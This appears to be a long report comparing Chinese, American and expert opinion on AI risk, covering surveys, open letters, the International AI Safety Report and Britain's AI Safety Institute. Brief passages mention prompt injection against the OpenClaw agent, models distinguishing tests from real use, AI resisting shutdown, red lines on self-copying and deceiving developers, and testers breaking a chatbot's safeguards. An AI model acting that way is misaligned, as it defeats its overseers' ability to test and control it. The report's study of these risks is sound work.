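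The two countries differed more over a pause. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% of respondents supported one, compared with 35% of the students. A Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation led by the scientist Zeng Yi, found that only 27% backed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. But 91% of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

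The students' support for regulation was also less unusual than it looks. In a late 2022 poll, almost the same share of American adults, 82%, wanted AI regulated. The students were unusual in being optimistic about AI as well. Corvino and Li note that in other countries, people who are hopeful about AI tend to want less regulation of it.

The Chinese students, however, worried more than American adults about AI's effects on their own lives. About 31% of the students were worried and 49% worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults who worried little or not at all in the Rethink Priorities survey. The students' answers show that people can be optimistic about AI's effects on society and still worry about its effects on themselves. But Chinese people in general may not have been more anxious than Americans, since students about to enter a difficult job market may have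 had more reason to worry than the average adult.

When asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students most often chose surveillance and loss of privacy, followed by existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival. People can rank existential risk high among their worries about AI and still consider it remote compared with nuclear war.

Corvino and Li warn against extending their results to the rest of China, because their respondents were young, highly educated and in Beijing. But many graduates of their universities go on to run ministries and companies, so the respondents' views could later matter out of proportion to their number.

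### Worry about jobs and about keeping up

Many respondents report anxiety about AI in Chinese surveys that include questions about it. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, surveyed 4,000 internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023, in 20 cities selected to represent urban China. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare the two rounds using scores out of 100 for agreement with each statement. Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points over the four years, and agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. The same change appeared among younger and older people, and among those with and without degrees.

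American concern also jumped in these years, so opinion in the two countries moved in the same direction from very different starting points. But in the Ipsos surveys, the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025. Different populations and questions may explain the conflict. Concern and optimism can also rise together. Worldwide, Ipsos found that more people in 2025 than in 2024 thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and more said it made them nervous.

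Yang and Zhang found that fear of not keeping up with technology had also grown, especially among people over 35 and those without a degree. More than 60% of respondents in 2023 said they were actively learning about AI. A pollster who asked only about use or interest might well have counted these people as enthusiasts.

*AI会不会抢走工作？* ("Will AI take our jobs?"), an article for China News Service (刘, 2026), reports a 2026 survey from the technology company Tencent and researchers at Fudan University that measured this fear of other people directly. Of respondents, 54.3% worried that AI would take their job, but 62.0% worried that somebody who understood AI better would replace them. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. Tencent sells AI products and benefits if people conclude that they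 need to learn to use them, but it had little reason to exaggerate how anxious its most skilled customers were.

It is harder to tell whether fear for jobs is growing. Wei describes a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about losing work to AI fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in 2025. The most common worry, at 45.8%, was that relying too much on AI would weaken people's own abilities. The 54.3% from Tencent and Fudan is not reliable evidence that concern about jobs rose sharply in 2026, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

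Press coverage in the second half of 2026 describes a darker mood. In August, ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) reported on workers adapting to AI as state policy promoted it. By October, Wong (2026), in *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security*, described anxiety about automation as overtaking environmental worries. The government's behaviour provides firmer evidence. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, reports that on 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how fast and how widely they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Official documents had discussed the risk to jobs before, but Farquharson considers such a clear call to slow adoption to be new. The guidelines show that officials took unemployment seriously, but warnings from economists could have prompted them without any change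 in public opinion.

### Why people in China are so positive

The simplest explanation is that people in China expect to gain from AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% across all countries. They were also among the most hopeful about its effects on their own jobs and the job market, whereas only 33% of Americans thought it would make their own jobs better. In the KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in China used AI regularly at work.

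But heavy use of AI does not by itself make people calm about it, either in China or among young Americans. The Tencent and Fudan survey found more anxiety among skilled users than among beginners. Expecting to benefit from AI may matter more than being familiar with it.

People may also worry less about AI companies if they trust the state to restrain them. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, two countries where people are optimistic about AI. The Beijing students, who wanted regulation and expected AI to do good, fit the same pattern. Xinhua lists "stronger legal safeguards" among its reasons for Chinese optimism, although a state news agency would be expected to praise the state's laws. It is also uncertain whether trust in government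 causes optimism about AI, because people who think their country is doing well may approve of both its government and its new technology.

Another possibility is that people learned to associate new technology with a better life during decades of rapid growth. Qian gives the example of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, where the economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. China had about 3,000 internet users in early 1995 and 22.5 million by the end of 2000. A family that went from farming to factory work to owning a car in that period had good reason to expect the next technology to help them too.

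Qian's main argument, however, is about the people for whom the same decade was a disaster. In 1997 the Chinese state decided to keep its strategic enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, with the worst losses in the industrial north-east. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang that had once supplied all of China's lathes and tower cranes, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

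Qian thinks Chinese society learned from this that nobody can stop such a change and that the only acceptable response is to adapt quickly. Someone who learned that lesson would download every new AI tool and tell a pollster that AI was a good thing, possibly out of fear. With youth unemployment near 17%, people have good reason to be afraid. If Qian is right, Americans who see confident rivals in China may be looking at people with worries much like their own.

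The surveys of anxiety support part of Qian's account, since people fear better-informed colleagues, worry increasingly about falling behind, and most are learning about AI. The historical part has less support. Chinese people in their early twenties do not remember the layoffs, yet few of them call AI's dangers very serious, so they would have to have learned the lesson from their parents. People in Indonesia and Thailand are also very optimistic, and those countries did not go through China's state-sector layoffs. A good test would compare the north-east with the Pearl River Delta. If Qian is right, people in the two regions should be similarly eager to use AI, but those in the north-east should be more afraid.

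### How much fear and sampling could distort the figures

Some of the optimism may be preference falsification, which means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because the private view seems risky to state. AI is a national priority in China, so a cautious person might prefer to praise it. Corvino and Li raise this problem about their own survey. It was anonymous, but students had to supply an ID from WeChat, China's main messaging app, to be paid. Corvino and Li were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority answer matched the government's position.

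Suppose that insincerity explains the whole gap between Chinese and American answers, and that every insincere answer was a positive one from someone in China who privately disagreed. To bring the Chinese figure for AI's benefits down from 85% to an American level of 45%, 40 out of every 85 positive answers, or 47%, would have to be false. The share would have to be 63% to close the gap in Edelman's figures, 29% to close the gap in KPMG's, and 35% to bring Xinhua's 69% down to 45%.

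Self-censorship rates near half seem too high for a question about technology, because Chinese respondents gave several answers that officials would not have welcomed. The students said surveillance was their main concern about AI. Most participants in the Tencent and Fudan survey feared for their jobs. In surveys by the Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, agreement that China's AI was among the best in the world fell from about 70 points to 60 between 2019 and 2023, while agreement that it could not match America's rose.

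A list experiment could measure how insincere survey answers are. Researchers give half of the respondents a few harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "AI will do more harm than good". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and researchers can learn this without anyone having to admit it.

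Sampling is a separate problem, because online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population. According to Stanford HAI, the differences between countries in the KPMG survey held after its researchers controlled for age and education. That is reassuring, but a Shanghai office worker and a farmer differ in other ways too. The Academy of Social Sciences found that people with less education worried more about losing their jobs to AI, so better-educated samples probably understate worry.

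Unrepresentative samples could not produce the whole gap either. If a survey reached only the most connected 60% of the population and 85% of those people were positive, then 51% of the country would be positive even if everyone it missed was negative. More realistic assumptions leave a larger gap. Suppose the survey reached 70% of people, 85% of them gave a positive answer, 60% of the rest would have done the same, and a fifth of all positive answers were insincere. The true figure for China would then be about 62%. Distortions this large would remove more than half of the difference between China and the United States but still leave China well ahead.

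Censorship can also affect opinion by limiting what people hear. A person who has never come across a serious argument about loss of control can sincerely say that it does not worry them. Farquharson describes state media as strikingly confident that society can cope with AI, with *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, presenting data labelling and the training of industrial robots as exciting new work. Readers who see mostly such articles would probably form a favourable view of AI.

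Chinese censors still allow some bad news about AI. China News Service reported on the fear of losing jobs, and Yang and Zhang observe that by 2023 the Chinese media were covering AI fraud, invasion of privacy and unemployment more than before. Alarm can also be low in countries with a free press, such as Japan and Italy, where only 12% and 13% of young people called AI's dangers very serious. Censorship may well reduce concern in China, but these surveys cannot show by how much.

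### The OpenClaw warnings of March 2026

The Chinese state can also make people more aware of AI's dangers when it chooses to. In March 2026, official warnings about OpenClaw reached a mass audience. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and can open files, send messages and carry out commands. With this access, it can do real damage if it misunderstands an instruction, or if an attacker hides a false instruction in a web page it reads.

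The warnings probably spread partly because they concerned a product that people could install that same day. Yang and Zhang found a similar pattern in 2023. That May, police publicised a case in which criminals used AI to cheat a company's legal representative in Fuzhou out of 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. Two months later, the Academy of Social Sciences asked people which recent AI news they had followed, and more had followed fraud than any other subject (49.4%). Yang and Zhang conclude that people pay attention to AI stories that could affect them personally.

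Fraud and insecure software are much narrower dangers than loss of control, and someone who removes an agent from a laptop is not necessarily worried about human survival. But an agent that deletes its owner's files against their wishes is a small, easily understood example of a machine not following instructions. People who have already heard an official warning about this agent may find scientists' warnings about far more capable systems less strange.

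The episode also matters for judging whether public opinion influences policy in China. A rise in concern before a new law might mean that voters had put pressure on politicians in the United States, whereas in China officials may have caused the rise themselves by publicising a danger they had already decided to act on. Concern that comes before a new rule is therefore weaker evidence of public influence in China than in the United States, unless the concern also came before the official warnings.

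## What AI researchers agree on, and who has heard them

Most AI researchers think that AI could do serious harm and that safety research deserves a higher priority. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and in 2023 only about a third thought slower progress would be better for humanity.

### The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that first surveyed the field in 2016. In autumn 2023, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The team asked about extinction in several ways and assigned the versions at random to see whether the wording changed the answers (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

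| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

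Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than people asked about AI in general, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps extinction is easier to imagine when the question supplies a cause. The 5% figure shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely extinction is.

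About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The researchers broadly agreed about safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it a higher priority. They were split on the pace of AI, with 35% preferring slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

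The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 also gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in a separate survey and got a median of 2%.

### Was the survey biased towards alarm?

Several researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which Dietterich does not take for granted. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam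 took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would wipe people out. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the six venues used to select respondents left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons.

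Grace answered that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She also defends the sample in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and participants were offered payment. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%.

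That last result is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the headline number. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich and van Erven's objection to the questions. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may just pick a small round number when asked for a percentage. Grace doubts this, because anyone who considered the risk negligible could have typed 0 or 1. But she also cites an experiment in which people gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. She concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and that many respondents may have been thinking of a disaster short of extinction.

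Their other forecasts support her caution. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, though the two are almost the same thing. They also thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but it needed about three. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. In a panel cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Such mistakes are a reason to distrust researchers' exact percentages, but not a reason to relax, since AI moved faster than the researchers expected.

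### What researchers worry about most

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), appears to contradict AI Impacts. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues think extinction gets more attention than researchers' views justify.

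However, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most about 10%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would put the group roughly level with malicious use. Extinction is a minority concern among researchers by either count, but somewhat more common than the 3% figure implies.

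The two teams also disagree about the response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures come from the same data. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. Counting only people who finished, the rate was about 5%, compared with 14% for the AI Impacts survey. Neither rate is high enough to rule out a skewed sample, though AI Impacts did more to check for one.

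Researchers who specialise in different risks do not share a main worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 international experts each chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 27% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 24%.

### Why researchers disagree about catastrophe

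Even senior AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are now two of the most prominent scientists warning of extinction.

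Field surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act more like an agent, with drives of its own, and so to resist being switched off. Their disagreement about catastrophe is largely about whether future AI will be more like a tool or an agent.

Even so, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% also thought people generally overstate such risks, at least one in five must have held both opinions. It is sensible to hold both, but campaigners on either side could quote only the one that supports their case.

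The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Most of the sample (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal, because they help with almost any goal. Field hopes that better explanation would narrow the gap. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their knowledge may be a result of their worry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the comparison between groups is rough.

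A researcher's employer may also affect their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know something that academics do not. They may also be inclined to expect rapid progress because they work among people whose careers depend on it.

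AI researchers seem to have become more supportive of slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The comparable share in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 35%, but that survey asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic, so part of the rise may come from the wording. If the new figure is right, researchers have moved closer to the American public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

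### The joint statements

Surveys get far less attention than open letters, which are signed by famous people and can be summed up in a headline. The main letters asked for very different things.

| Statement | Signatories include | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
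| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A global priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Zhang | A ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |
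| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the one-sentence extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reproduces the statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no measures, people who disagreed about other things could sign it, including the heads of the three companies. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

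The pause letter, written by the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had the opposite problem. Its demand was so definite that anyone could check whether companies obeyed, and none of the leading laboratories announced a pause. The institute also organised the superintelligence statement, whose supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security. Support that broad may impress politicians, but it is weak evidence of what researchers think, since many signatories were not researchers.

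*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is unusual because its signatories build the systems it discusses. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support work on the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that no company or country can safely slow down alone. That September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, went further and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

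Signatures on a letter are mainly useful as evidence of who is willing to be associated with its demand, and the Chinese names are the most interesting for that purpose. Signatures can't show how many researchers agree with the letter, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign.

### The Chinese signatories

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, signed the extinction statement, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang and Yao, the Turing Award winner who also teaches at Tsinghua, later signed the superintelligence statement. By then both had been taking part for two years in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

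The dialogues began in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and moved to Beijing in March 2024. The participants in Beijing agreed on red lines for AI systems: they should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers. Meetings in Venice and Shanghai followed. The participants have included Xue Lan, who chaired the Chinese science ministry's expert committee, which wrote in 2021 about keeping AI under human control.

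Although fewer people have heard of these meetings, they may matter more to governments than the open letters. An official could put a red line on self-copying into a standard, but could not do that with "a global priority." The Chinese participants also already advise their government, so they do not need press coverage to reach it.

But the same few people keep appearing, and they cannot speak for Chinese researchers in general. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to human-like intelligence. His argument casts doubt on whether today's systems lead to the danger, but it does not imply that advanced AI would be safe. LeCun makes a similar criticism in the West. In an AAAI survey of 475 members, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought scaling up current methods was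 unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Surveys provide only limited evidence about the rest of China's researchers. In O'Donovan's survey, about 8% of respondents who named a country (some 300 people) worked in China, and the questionnaire was only in English. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others did. Asia includes many countries besides China, but the result doesn't support the idea that worry about extinction is peculiar to the West.

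### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit wanted an account of the science that did not depend on who had signed the latest letter. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then a full draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The panel gives technical comments, but the writers decide what to do with them. In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Leaving out that step made Bengio's team more independent, but governments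 can more easily ignore a text they have not approved.

The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, although researchers from American universities wrote much of the text. Yao and Zhang were among the senior advisers. So were Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is a "normal technology". If a finding is acceptable to both Hinton and Narayanan, it probably reflects the evidence fairly.

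The 2026 edition treats several harms as well documented, including AI-made scams and fraud and the use of AI in real cyberattacks, though data on how common the scams are remain poor. It also treats as established that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which means testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. It leaves open whether new models could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help, but this does not show that the models would give it. The edition considers it plausible that progress to 2030 would stall, continue or speed up dramatically. It covers loss of control in a chapter on malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

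Neither the report nor its panel endorses any policy. Bengio and colleagues describe their job as supplying evidence, and they leave open the dilemma that governments may lock in useless rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Diplomacy is probably another reason, since countries that regulate AI in very different ways would find it hard to keep nominating experts to a body that told them which way was right. As a result, an official whom the report convinces of the danger still has to look elsewhere for a rule to adopt.

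The report did reach Chinese readers. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, introduced it for a Fudan University research centre and linked to a longer article on WeChat. The state newspaper China Daily also covered it in English, in Xu's (2026) *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, which emphasised China's part in the project and the attention it gave to China's safety framework. Coverage like that presents China to foreigners as a responsible participant, and is weak evidence that ordinary Chinese people heard the warnings.

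### Experts are more hopeful than the public

On most everyday questions about AI, the public is more worried than experts are. In 2024 the Pew Research Center compared American adults with about 1,000 AI experts, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) gives the main results.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts (%) | US public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
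| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19 | 5 |

Experts may be more hopeful because they know what the technology can do, but they also have unusually good career prospects if it succeeds. Knowing how a model works does not make someone an authority on the labour market, so experts' view of jobs is not necessarily more accurate than the public's.

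Experts and the public disagree mainly about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives at all, compared with under 1% of researchers. In Pew's comparison, experts and the public also both wanted more regulation. So a politician who wanted to regulate AI could cite both groups, even though they expect quite different futures.

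### Does hearing that experts agree change minds?

Climate researchers have studied this question for over a decade. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that people's estimate of scientific agreement is a "gateway belief". Most people underestimate how many climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. When told the figure is 97%, they raise their estimate. This makes them slightly more likely to accept that warming is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. Both changes then increase their support for action.

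In a study published in 2024, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in 27 countries to test the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of the agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not directly increase support for public action. If the same is true of AI, publicising expert agreement would raise concern a little and do less to build support for the laws that campaigners want.

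Experiments on AI have mostly tested arguments rather than telling people how many experts agree. One such argument, Zhang and Dafoe's message about the threat to humanity, had no effect in 2018. Kestin and Soares found a larger effect at Harvard in March 2026, when Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then took questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. There was no control group, and people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical, so the result shows at most that a live argument can raise the estimates of interested newcomers.

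The climate message would also be hard to copy, because AI has no equivalent of the 97%. An accurate version would be that half of researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. That could alarm people who had assumed the risk was zero, but it would reassure Soares's audience, whose estimates started at around 50%. With 73% of Americans already concerned about human survival, it is unclear which reaction would be more common. Campaigners might do better with the finding that 70% of researchers want safety research to have a higher priority, which is closer to a consensus and concerns something a government could fund.

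## Britain: from expert warnings to a state testing institute

In 2023 warnings about AI reached Britain's prime minister within weeks, and by the end of the year his government had founded an institute to test the most capable models. Three years later the institute had wide influence but still needed AI companies' permission to test their models.

### From the open letters to Downing Street

In early 2023 the government was fairly relaxed about AI risk. Its March white paper on AI regulation described existential risk as "high impact, low probability". The pause letter appeared the same month, and in April the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* of a race to build "God-like AI". That spring the government also set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a structure like that of its Covid vaccine unit. The taskforce was at first meant to build up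 Britain's own AI capability.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before.

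Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME for *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May, after the meeting, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have merged two conversations. Its publication cannot have prompted the meeting, but the pause letter and the excitement about ChatGPT could have. Sunak also persuaded all three companies to let the taskforce test their models before release.

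In June Sunak announced a global summit and told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that month and focused it more on safety. Yoshua Bengio joined it as an adviser. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research funding agency, helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative.

In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, published a paper on regulating "frontier" models, written with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The think tank presented it to Sunak's advisers in Downing Street. By September the government had renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would concentrate on frontier AI. The government did not adopt the paper's most demanding idea, requiring licences for the most powerful models.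 The specialists therefore seem to have influenced the government's concerns more than its requirements for companies.

Critics thought the circle of advisers was too narrow, and several of the advisers had ties to effective altruism. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talk of future catastrophe distracted from present harms such as bias. Companies can also gain from a debate about future models, because officials then need to consult them. Lobbying skill alone does not explain the change. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at lobbying. ChatGPT created an opening for people who already had proposals, as Kingdon would have predicted.

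Sunak also had a national motive. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an effort to put Britain at the forefront of the subject. That ambition could explain why he wanted a summit on AI, but a summit on investment would have served it too, so the experts' influence is clearest in his choice of safety as the theme.

### What countries agreed at Bletchley

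The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He largely succeeded. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems of control as well as deliberate misuse.

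Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies based on those risks, to support an international research network, and to meet again in 2024. They put a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on companies that develop frontier models, but only encouraged those companies to be open about their plans. Each country could classify risks in its own way. The Declaration sets no pause, licensing requirement, danger threshold or penalty, so a government could sign it without changing anything at home.

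The American and Chinese signatures mattered because companies in those two countries lead the development of frontier AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that some people had opposed even inviting China, while others had thought agreement with it impossible. With both names on the text, neither government could easily argue that its rival denied the danger. But signing required little of either government, and fewer countries joined the more practical agreement. The AI Safety Institute later reported that 11 countries, not including China, and the leading companies had agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

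The United States cooperated with Britain but announced its own testing institute at the summit, which Bloomberg interpreted as reluctance to let an ally lead. The summit's participants also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

### What the institute can and cannot do

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. By then its staff had learned how little power they had over the companies. TIME reports that officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the companies flatly refused because they feared theft and similar demands from other governments. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

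The testers settled for testing models on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because a company that could see them might adjust its model to pass. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, they ask it about a harmless virus that takes similar skills to make.

The institute has become good at this work. It had tested 16 models by early 2025, at least three of them before release, and the think tank CEPA later put the total above 30. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, and that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When they find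 a weakness, they tell the company, which tries to fix it. Companies benefit from cooperating because they get skilled testing at little cost.

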